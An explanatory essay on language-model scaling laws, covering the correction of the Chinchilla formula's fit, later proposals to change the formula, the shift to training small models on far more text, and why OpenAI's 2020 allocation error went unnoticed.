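The formula in the Chinchilla paper is inconsistent with the paper's other results. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Chinchilla Scaling* that the formula's constants imply about 70 tokens per parameter, while the paper's other two methods supported 20, the ratio DeepMind used to train Chinchilla.

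Besiroglu's team, at the research organisation Epoch AI, didn't have DeepMind's data. It reconstructed 245 training runs from a published graph, reading each model's size and compute from the position of its dot and its loss from the colour. After leaving out five outliers with very little text for their size, it fitted the formula again:

| | E | A | α | B | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.69 | 406 | 0.339 | 411 | 0.285 |
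| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.82 | 482 | 0.348 | 2,085 | 0.366 |

With the new constants, the best ratio is about 20 tokens per parameter, and the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.51, in line with DeepMind's other two methods. For GPT-3's compute budget, the constants give a best split of about 53 billion parameters and 990 billion tokens.

This happened because DeepMind's fitting program averaged the errors over all the runs instead of adding them up, and the resulting small numbers made it stop too early. One of the lead researchers at DeepMind confirmed this. The paper also rounded β from 0.285 to 0.28, which changes the token term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens.

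The early stopping also explained why DeepMind's reported interval for the exponent on model size, 0.454 to 0.455, was implausibly narrow. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that an interval this narrow would have taken about 600,000 training runs. Their own estimate is far less certain, and for budgets of 10²⁶ operations and above, it is consistent with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter.

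A year later, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, also found that the sizes DeepMind listed for its models differ by up to 15.2% from the sizes calculated from their layers and widths. The best ratio stayed near 20 tokens per parameter whether they used DeepMind's sizes, the calculated sizes, or a third set that nearly reproduces DeepMind's list.

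They then deliberately altered the model sizes to test how well the result held up. Multiplying every size by the same number changes the ratio of data to model size, but the ratio still stays constant as compute budgets grow. Adding the same number of parameters to every model distorts the result more, because it changes small models by a larger percentage than large ones and so changes the slope of the trend. Counting or leaving out the embedding tables is an error of roughly this kind.

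*On the origin of neural scaling laws* found that a neural network or another flexible method fits DeepMind's measurements better than the formula does. But using the neural network to find the best model size at each compute budget gave similar answers, so the near-even split doesn't depend on having exactly the right formula.

All three checks reuse DeepMind's measurements, so they would not reveal a fault in the training runs. Finding one would require other laboratories to train their own models, and Besiroglu and colleagues cite two that did. Google's PaLM 2 team also found that parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate. The Chinese company DeepSeek found roughly proportional growth, but with fewer tokens per parameter when the text was higher quality.

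### Proposals to change the formula

The 2022 formula adds the effects of size and data, so it assumes that extra text lowers the loss by the same amount for a small model as for a large one. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, tested this at Meta on two newer sets of training runs and found that extra text helps large models more. They changed the formula to:

L = E + (A / N^α + B / D^β)^k

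When k = 1, this reduces to the original form. Fits to the new data gave values of k between 0.31 and 0.45. For the runs furthest beyond the fitted range, the average error fell from 5.2% to 0.7% on one dataset, but only from 2.5% to 2.3% on the other.

On Farseer, a public set of 404 runs, the old and new formulas recommend tokens-per-parameter ratios that differ about tenfold at ten times the compute of the largest runs. Under the new formula, the best ratio falls as compute budgets grow on Farseer but rises on Meta's own runs. On DeepMind's original measurements, k is much closer to 1 and the new formula is about as accurate as the old one. The criticism therefore does not undermine Chinchilla's design, but 20 tokens per parameter looks more like a property of DeepMind's models and text than a general constant.

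*Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It proposes that α and β are always one third, so the best ratio is the same at every budget. To get that ratio, divide the token constant by the parameter constant and cube the result. The paper reports that this agrees with both DeepMind's data and the Farseer runs, in which Videau and colleagues found a falling ratio. The two accounts are evidently hard to tell apart at the budgets tested so far, but they imply very different choices for a much larger model.

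Other work also finds that the answer depends on the method. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) argues that fitting parabolas to the valleys produces systematic errors, for example when the tested sizes aren't centred on the best one. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) adds batch size and the number of steps to the formula. Its result agrees with a direct fit of the 2022 formula only over a fairly small range of budgets, and the paper warns against relying on its version to choose a model's size.

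DeepMind's formula also assumes that nearly all the text is new to the model. Developers who run short of text have to repeat or paraphrase it. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) extends the formula to these cases by converting repeated and paraphrased tokens into an equivalent number of new ones.

None of these proposals restores the 2020 rule. They differ on whether, and by how much, the best ratio changes as compute budgets grow, but these differences are much smaller than DeepMind's correction to that rule.

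### Why developers now use far more text

The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter does not account for the compute needed to run the finished model, which is about two operations per parameter for each token of input or output. Kaplan and colleagues had already mentioned this compute as a reason to choose a smaller model.

Suppose a developer wants Chinchilla's loss from a model half the size. With Epoch AI's constants, a 35-billion-parameter model would need about 3.65 trillion tokens, or 104 per parameter, and training would take 30% more compute. In use, the smaller model needs 70 billion fewer operations per token, so the savings offset the extra training compute after about 2.5 trillion tokens. A service handling 100 million requests a day, at 1,000 tokens each, would process that many in less than four weeks.

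Developers have gone much further than this. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) lists Meta's Llama 2 7B, trained on 2 trillion tokens (about 290 per parameter), and Google's Gemma 7B, trained on 6 trillion (about 860), and Gemma 2 9B, trained on 8 trillion (about 890). *Agentic Large Language Models* puts Meta's Llama 3 8B at about 1,900 tokens per parameter, nearly a hundred times Chinchilla's ratio and over a thousand times GPT-3's.

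Training a small model on more and more text brings diminishing returns. In the 2022 formula, the model's loss cannot fall below E + A / N^α, however much text it is trained on. With Epoch AI's constants, no amount of text would bring an 8-billion-parameter model down to Chinchilla's loss. A developer who trains a model of that size on trillions of tokens accepts somewhat worse performance because the model is much cheaper to run.

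The newer practice of having a model attempt the same problem many times strengthens the case for small models. More attempts improve the chance that at least one is right, and a smaller model can make more of them for the same money. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* finds that when one budget must cover both training and repeated attempts, the best choice is a smaller model trained on far more text than DeepMind's rule suggests.

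## Whether the allocation error could have been found in 2020

OpenAI could have discovered, with a few thousand dollars of compute, that its 2020 rule put too much of a compute budget into model size. In 2024, researchers reproduced the error and corrected it using only models smaller than GPT-2. Several signs of the error had been published by January 2020, some in OpenAI's own paper. But the error came from details that looked harmless, and the misleading results fitted a straight line as well as the correct ones did.

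### What caused the disagreement

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning-rate schedule for the error. OpenAI raised the learning rate from zero over the first 3,000 steps of a run, a phase called warmup, and then lowered it along a cosine curve that reached zero after about 131 billion tokens. *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* (2024) explains that the best result after a given number of steps comes from a schedule of exactly that length, because much of the improvement comes as the learning rate falls. The loss 5 billion tokens into a 131-billion-token run is therefore higher than it would be at the end of a run planned for 5 billion.

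DeepMind's team had shown that a mismatched schedule raises the loss, but not that it changes the best split between model size and data. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues tested whether it does in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024). They trained models of 16 sizes, from 5 million to 901 million parameters. They started with OpenAI's batch size and schedule, then corrected one suspected fault after another. In the table, the best model size grows as compute raised to the exponent shown. These results are for models trained on filtered web pages, and a second dataset gave similar results.

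| Version | Exponent | Best tokens per parameter, across all budgets |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of OpenAI's setup | 0.84 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Last layer counted | 0.71 | 9 to 232 |
| Warmup shortened for small models | 0.60 | 7 to 50 |
| Learning-rate decay matched to run length | 0.57 | 10 to 39 |
| Batch size and other training settings tuned for each model size, no decay | 0.50 | 14 to 16 |

Matching the decay to the run length barely changed the exponent, and the final version reached DeepMind's 0.50 with a learning rate that never decayed at all. DeepMind therefore had the right answer but, at least at this scale, the wrong explanation for OpenAI's. (Decay still lowers the loss, and the benefit grows with the budget.)

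The faults that mattered all distorted the results for small models more than for large ones. Kaplan and colleagues left out the last layer, which turns the model's internal values into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, when they counted parameters and compute. Leaving it out understates the compute by roughly 10% for the larger models in the 2024 experiments and by roughly 90% for the smallest.

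The warmup lasted 1.57 billion tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 5 million parameters needs only 100 million, so its training would end less than a tenth of the way through the warmup. With OpenAI's schedule, small models did best when they trained on far more text than they should have needed, because they had to get past the warmup. This made extra text look much more useful at small compute budgets than at larger ones.

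OpenAI's fixed batch of about 524,000 tokens had a similar effect, because at that size 100 million tokens amount to fewer than 200 steps. Kaplan and colleagues noticed this fault, one of the three, and corrected for it mathematically, which lowered their exponent from 0.88 to the 0.73 they recommended. Porian and colleagues got 0.72 when they tuned the batch size but restored the other two faults, which account for most of the remaining gap.

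Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached a similar conclusion mainly through algebra. If N leaves out the embedding tables, then for models shaped like DeepMind's:

total parameters ≈ N + 47,491 × N^(1/3)

By this formula, a model with N = 1 million has 5.7 million parameters in total, and one with N = 1 billion has 1.05 billion. The total grows 182-fold, while N, which excludes the tables, grows a thousandfold.

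Pearce and Song put this relation into DeepMind's loss formula and simulated training curves for 20 models covering OpenAI's range of sizes. When they left out the embedding tables, the best size grew as C^0.74 with DeepMind's constants and C^0.78 with Epoch AI's. With all parameters counted, the same constants imply only C^0.46 and C^0.51. They then trained five tiny models, the largest with 4.6 million parameters, and got an exponent of 0.49 when they counted every parameter and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

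Schaeffer and colleagues subtracted about 40 million from each model's parameter count in DeepMind's data, and the exponent α in the loss formula fell from about 0.35 to 0.20. A lower α makes the best model size appear to grow faster with compute.

The two explanations from 2024 differ less than they appear to. Pearce and Song call the embedding count the main cause, whereas the last layer accounts for less than half of the total fall in the exponent in Porian and colleagues' experiments. But Pearce and Song were explaining OpenAI's corrected exponent of 0.73, not the raw 0.88, and their simulated models went down to 790 parameters, a size at which the embedding tables are much larger than the rest of the model.

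### What the experiments would have cost

The largest compute budget in Porian and colleagues' comparisons was 2.56 × 10¹⁹ operations, about 1/12,000 of GPT-3's. The table shows the compute for each part of the work, as a share of GPT-3's and in dollars at the price Li assumed for GPT-3.

| Experiment | Operations | Share of GPT-3's compute | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One full set of runs with a fixed schedule | 1.54 × 10²⁰ | 0.05% | $2,300 |
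| One full set with decay matched to run length | 2.99 × 10²⁰ | 0.10% | $4,400 |
| Search for the best training settings | 2.04 × 10²⁰ | 0.06% | $3,000 |

Reproducing OpenAI's result, shortening the warmup and using the tuned settings each required a set of fixed-schedule runs. Counting the last layer required only a different analysis of the same runs. On one dataset, the whole sequence therefore takes about 9.7 × 10²⁰ operations (about 11 petaflop/s-days), which is 0.3% of GPT-3's compute and costs roughly $14,000. OpenAI's largest scaling-law model alone would have used about 14 petaflop/s-days if it trained for the standard number of steps.

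Someone who started with the corrected version would have needed only the search for settings and one set of runs, which would have cost about $5,300. Porian and colleagues judged afterwards that a much smaller search, costing about $200, would have found similar settings. They also extrapolated from their small runs to Chinchilla's compute budget, which was 23,000 times their largest, and predicted a model size within 15% of Chinchilla's.

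Pearce and Song's five tiny models took even less compute, under a millionth of GPT-3's in total, including runs at four learning rates for each model. Anyone could have trained these models in 2020, though Pearce and Song's algebra wasn't possible then because it starts from DeepMind's 2022 formula.

The two models in DeepMind's direct test of the two rules would have cost about $29,000 at Li's price, but a single test of this kind in 2020 could easily have favoured the wrong rule. Under the 2022 formula, the losses of two models at exactly the recommended sizes should differ by only 0.009 to 0.014 nats, which is less than the usual difference between repeated runs of one model. Training many sizes at each of several budgets is more reliable, because the fit then draws on dozens of runs.

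Outsiders would have had to train their own models, since OpenAI's measurements are not public. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) still uses Porian and colleagues' runs as a substitute for those measurements.

### Earlier findings that disagreed

Two earlier papers differed on how data and model size should grow together. Hestness and colleagues measured the relation in 2017 as part of their study of error curves. *One Epoch Is All You Need* (Komatsuzaki, 2019) proposed a constant ratio of data to model size. The table converts both results into the same terms.

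| Result | Increase in text when model size doubles |
|---|---|
| Hestness and colleagues, two-layer recurrent networks | 2.7 times |
| Hestness and colleagues, four-layer recurrent networks | 2.4 times |
| Komatsuzaki | 2 times |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | about 2 times |
| Kaplan and colleagues, to avoid overfitting | 1.7 times |
| Kaplan and colleagues, for the best use of compute | 1.3 times |

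The 2017 study did not directly answer OpenAI's question, because the researchers looked for the network size with the lowest loss for each amount of text, regardless of compute. They also used recurrent networks, and a Transformer might have behaved differently. But OpenAI also estimated how much data a model needs to avoid overfitting, which is nearly the same question the 2017 researchers studied. They had found that data had to grow faster than model size, while OpenAI found that it could grow more slowly. Kaplan and colleagues mentioned the conflict in their review of earlier work but did not try to explain it.

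Komatsuzaki, then at Georgia Tech, published his paper seven months before OpenAI published its scaling laws. He mainly advised collecting more text and training on it only once, because researchers were training models on the same text dozens of times. He also asked how large a model should be for a given amount of text. He trained Transformers with 18, 45 and 128 million parameters and compared their losses at equal compute.

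| Parameters | Tokens per parameter for which this size was best |
|---|---|
| 18 million | up to 11.5 |
| 45 million | 1.8 to 12.9 |
| 128 million | 1.5 or more |

All three ranges include the ratios from 1.8 to 11.5. Komatsuzaki took the geometric mean, about 5, as a rule of thumb for models of any size. If the ratio is constant, model size and text both grow as the square root of compute, the even split that DeepMind announced nearly three years later. For GPT-3's compute budget, a ratio of 5 gives 102 billion parameters and 510 billion tokens. By the 2022 formula, this allocation would have removed more than half of GPT-3's loss penalty.

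Komatsuzaki's evidence only weakly supported his conclusion. He assumed that the ratio was constant, but his three ranges are wide enough to fit OpenAI's rule too. If the best ratio had been 10 for the smallest model and had fallen as fast as OpenAI's rule implies, it would have been about 3 for the largest, which is also within range.

In early 2020, Komatsuzaki's paper probably looked like support for OpenAI's rule. He estimated that GPT-2 had processed 106 tokens per parameter, or 530 if it had gone through its text 100 times instead of 20. By his rule, GPT-2 was far too small for its compute, and OpenAI's rule implied the same. Kaplan and colleagues cited him and saw "some parallels" with their own findings. At 14 petaflop/s-days, about the compute of their largest run, their rule recommends roughly 7 tokens per parameter, close to what his rule recommends. The two rules diverge only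 at larger budgets, such as GPT-3's, where OpenAI's rule recommends 0.5 tokens per parameter.

Researchers also had evidence that longer training helped, since RoBERTa had improved greatly on BERT at the same size. That showed that BERT's training had stopped too early, but it gave little evidence of how the best split of compute between model size and training data changes with the budget.

### Caveats in OpenAI's own paper

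Kaplan and colleagues tested various learning-rate schedules on a 3-million-parameter model and concluded that the choice was "mostly irrelevant", as long as the schedule included a warmup and a final decay. They described results "at convergence", meaning at the end of long runs, as largely independent of the schedule.

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" reported that its learning-rate schedule did no harm to finished runs, but its rule for dividing compute tells developers to stop well before convergence, and it used the same schedule to compare unfinished runs. The test of schedules was also noisy. Repeated runs differed by about 0.05 nats, roughly twice the loss that GPT-3's poor split of compute between model size and data later added.

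"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) came close to identifying the problem. Its list of caveats says that short runs might work better with a higher learning rate, which had not been tried, and that some other setting that affected scaling might have been left untuned.

Another clue was that, in one of their graphs, the best number of training steps hardly grew with compute. By their fit, a million times more compute called for only about 1.5 times as many steps. They welcomed this because it meant that a developer with enough processors could train a much larger model in almost the same time. Porian and colleagues point out that for many budgets in that graph, the best number of steps is close to or below 3,000, the length of the warmup. The number may have looked nearly constant partly because small models needed that many steps just to finish the warmup.

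### The laws that contradicted each other

The clearest warning was the conflict between OpenAI's compute law and its data law, which follows from their exponents:

1. With a growing budget, the recommended amount of text grows as C^0.26.
2. By the data law, loss can fall no faster than D^−0.095. Combining the two exponents gives a lower limit that falls as about C^−0.025.
3. By the compute law, loss falls as C^−0.050, about twice as fast.

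A curve that falls twice as fast as its supposed lower limit must eventually drop below it. Kaplan and colleagues noted the odd implication that a model would overfit even if it never saw the same text twice.

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" estimates that the two laws cross at roughly 10,000 petaflop/s-days, but this estimate is very sensitive to the constants. The laws cross at about 11,000 petaflop/s-days with the formula for text in the paper's appendix, and at about 106,000 with the slightly different formula in the main text. GPT-3's training compute was 3,640 petaflop/s-days, below both figures.

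In discussing the conflict, Kaplan and colleagues did not consider in print that their rule might supply too little text. Yet their own result on overfitting pointed that way, because it required text to grow as N^0.74. Since compute is proportional to N × D, keeping to that requirement gives:

N ∝ C^(1/1.74) = C^0.57 and D ∝ C^0.43

That is about two-thirds of the way from OpenAI's rule to an even split. But it would have been a guess, because the researchers had measured overfitting on models that went through a limited dataset repeatedly, and the result might not apply to a single pass. It also conflicted with their direct measurements of the best model size, which they had good reason to trust more.

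### The discussion in late 2020

Henighan and colleagues returned to the contradiction in October 2020 and also found it in models that generate images. They wrote that they were not certain how to resolve it, but suggested that the compute curve would bend near the crossing and follow the data law from then on.

In *The scaling inconsistency*, the blogger nostalgebraist argued that if the curve bends that way, the amount of data, rather than model size, will soon limit performance. This was close to DeepMind's later message that large models needed more text, but nostalgebraist expected the change to come in the future, while according to DeepMind, GPT-3 was already well past that point.

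The October paper also seemed to confirm the 2020 rule. For images of 16 by 16 pixels, the best model size grew as C^0.74, almost the same as for language. But according to Porian and colleagues, both studies had the same faults: they left the last layer uncounted and used too long a warmup. Several of the same researchers had worked on both. The shared method, rather than a general law, could therefore have produced the agreement between images and text.

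### Why a careful team could miss it

Researchers often find mistakes because a result looks wrong, as Hestness and colleagues did when their curves deviated from the line. OpenAI's allocation results did not look wrong. In the 2024 reproduction, the power law with the wrong exponent had an R² of 0.999 (1 would be a perfect fit), while the corrected one had 0.997.

The loss curve also looked right. The long warmup and large batches raised the losses of small models, and leaving out the last layer understated their compute. Porian and colleagues found that these errors almost exactly cancelled, so correcting them barely changed the curve of loss against compute. This helps explain why OpenAI forecast GPT-3's loss so well even though its advice on model size was wrong.

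The exponent that Kaplan and colleagues calculated from their loss formula agreed with the one they measured directly. Both figures depended on the same training runs, so the agreement was a weaker check than it seemed.

Each choice was defensible. Leaving out the embedding tables made models of different depths follow one clean trend, and a 3,000-step warmup is short in a run of 250,000 steps. Correcting only one fault would not have revealed the even split between model size and data, because counting the last layer without correcting anything else still leaves the exponent for model size at about 0.7.

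The 2024 experiments make the error look easier to find than it was in 2020. Porian and colleagues knew they were looking for an exponent of 0.50. They also chose their training settings using runs of 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio DeepMind had found in 2022. They checked this choice and found that it probably had little effect on their result, but nobody in 2020 would have known to use that ratio.

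On the other hand, DeepMind reached the even split without knowing what had gone wrong at OpenAI. It only had to train many model sizes at several fixed compute budgets, using suitable settings for each run. Google's T5 team had already made a small comparison of this kind in 2019. OpenAI could therefore have found the error without spotting the three hidden faults, if it had doubted its rule enough to measure the best split again in a different way.

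The contradiction between OpenAI's own scaling laws was a good reason to make a second measurement. By the 2022 formula, a better split would have matched GPT-3's loss for about $2 million less, at Li's price. The measurement would have cost $5,300, so it was worth making even with only a 1 in 300 chance of success, leaving aside the researchers' time. But nobody at OpenAI could have known the size of that saving in advance, and the team was about to train a model that would work according to its existing laws.

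GPT-3 then worked, which removed the most obvious reason to revisit the allocation. Its loss was close to the forecast, and there was no model trained with the same compute but a better split between model size and data to compare it with. The experiments would have cost other laboratories no more than they would have cost OpenAI, and those laboratories had longer to run them. DeepMind still trained Gopher at the end of 2020. Fifteen months later, it published the experiments showing that Gopher was several times too large for its compute.
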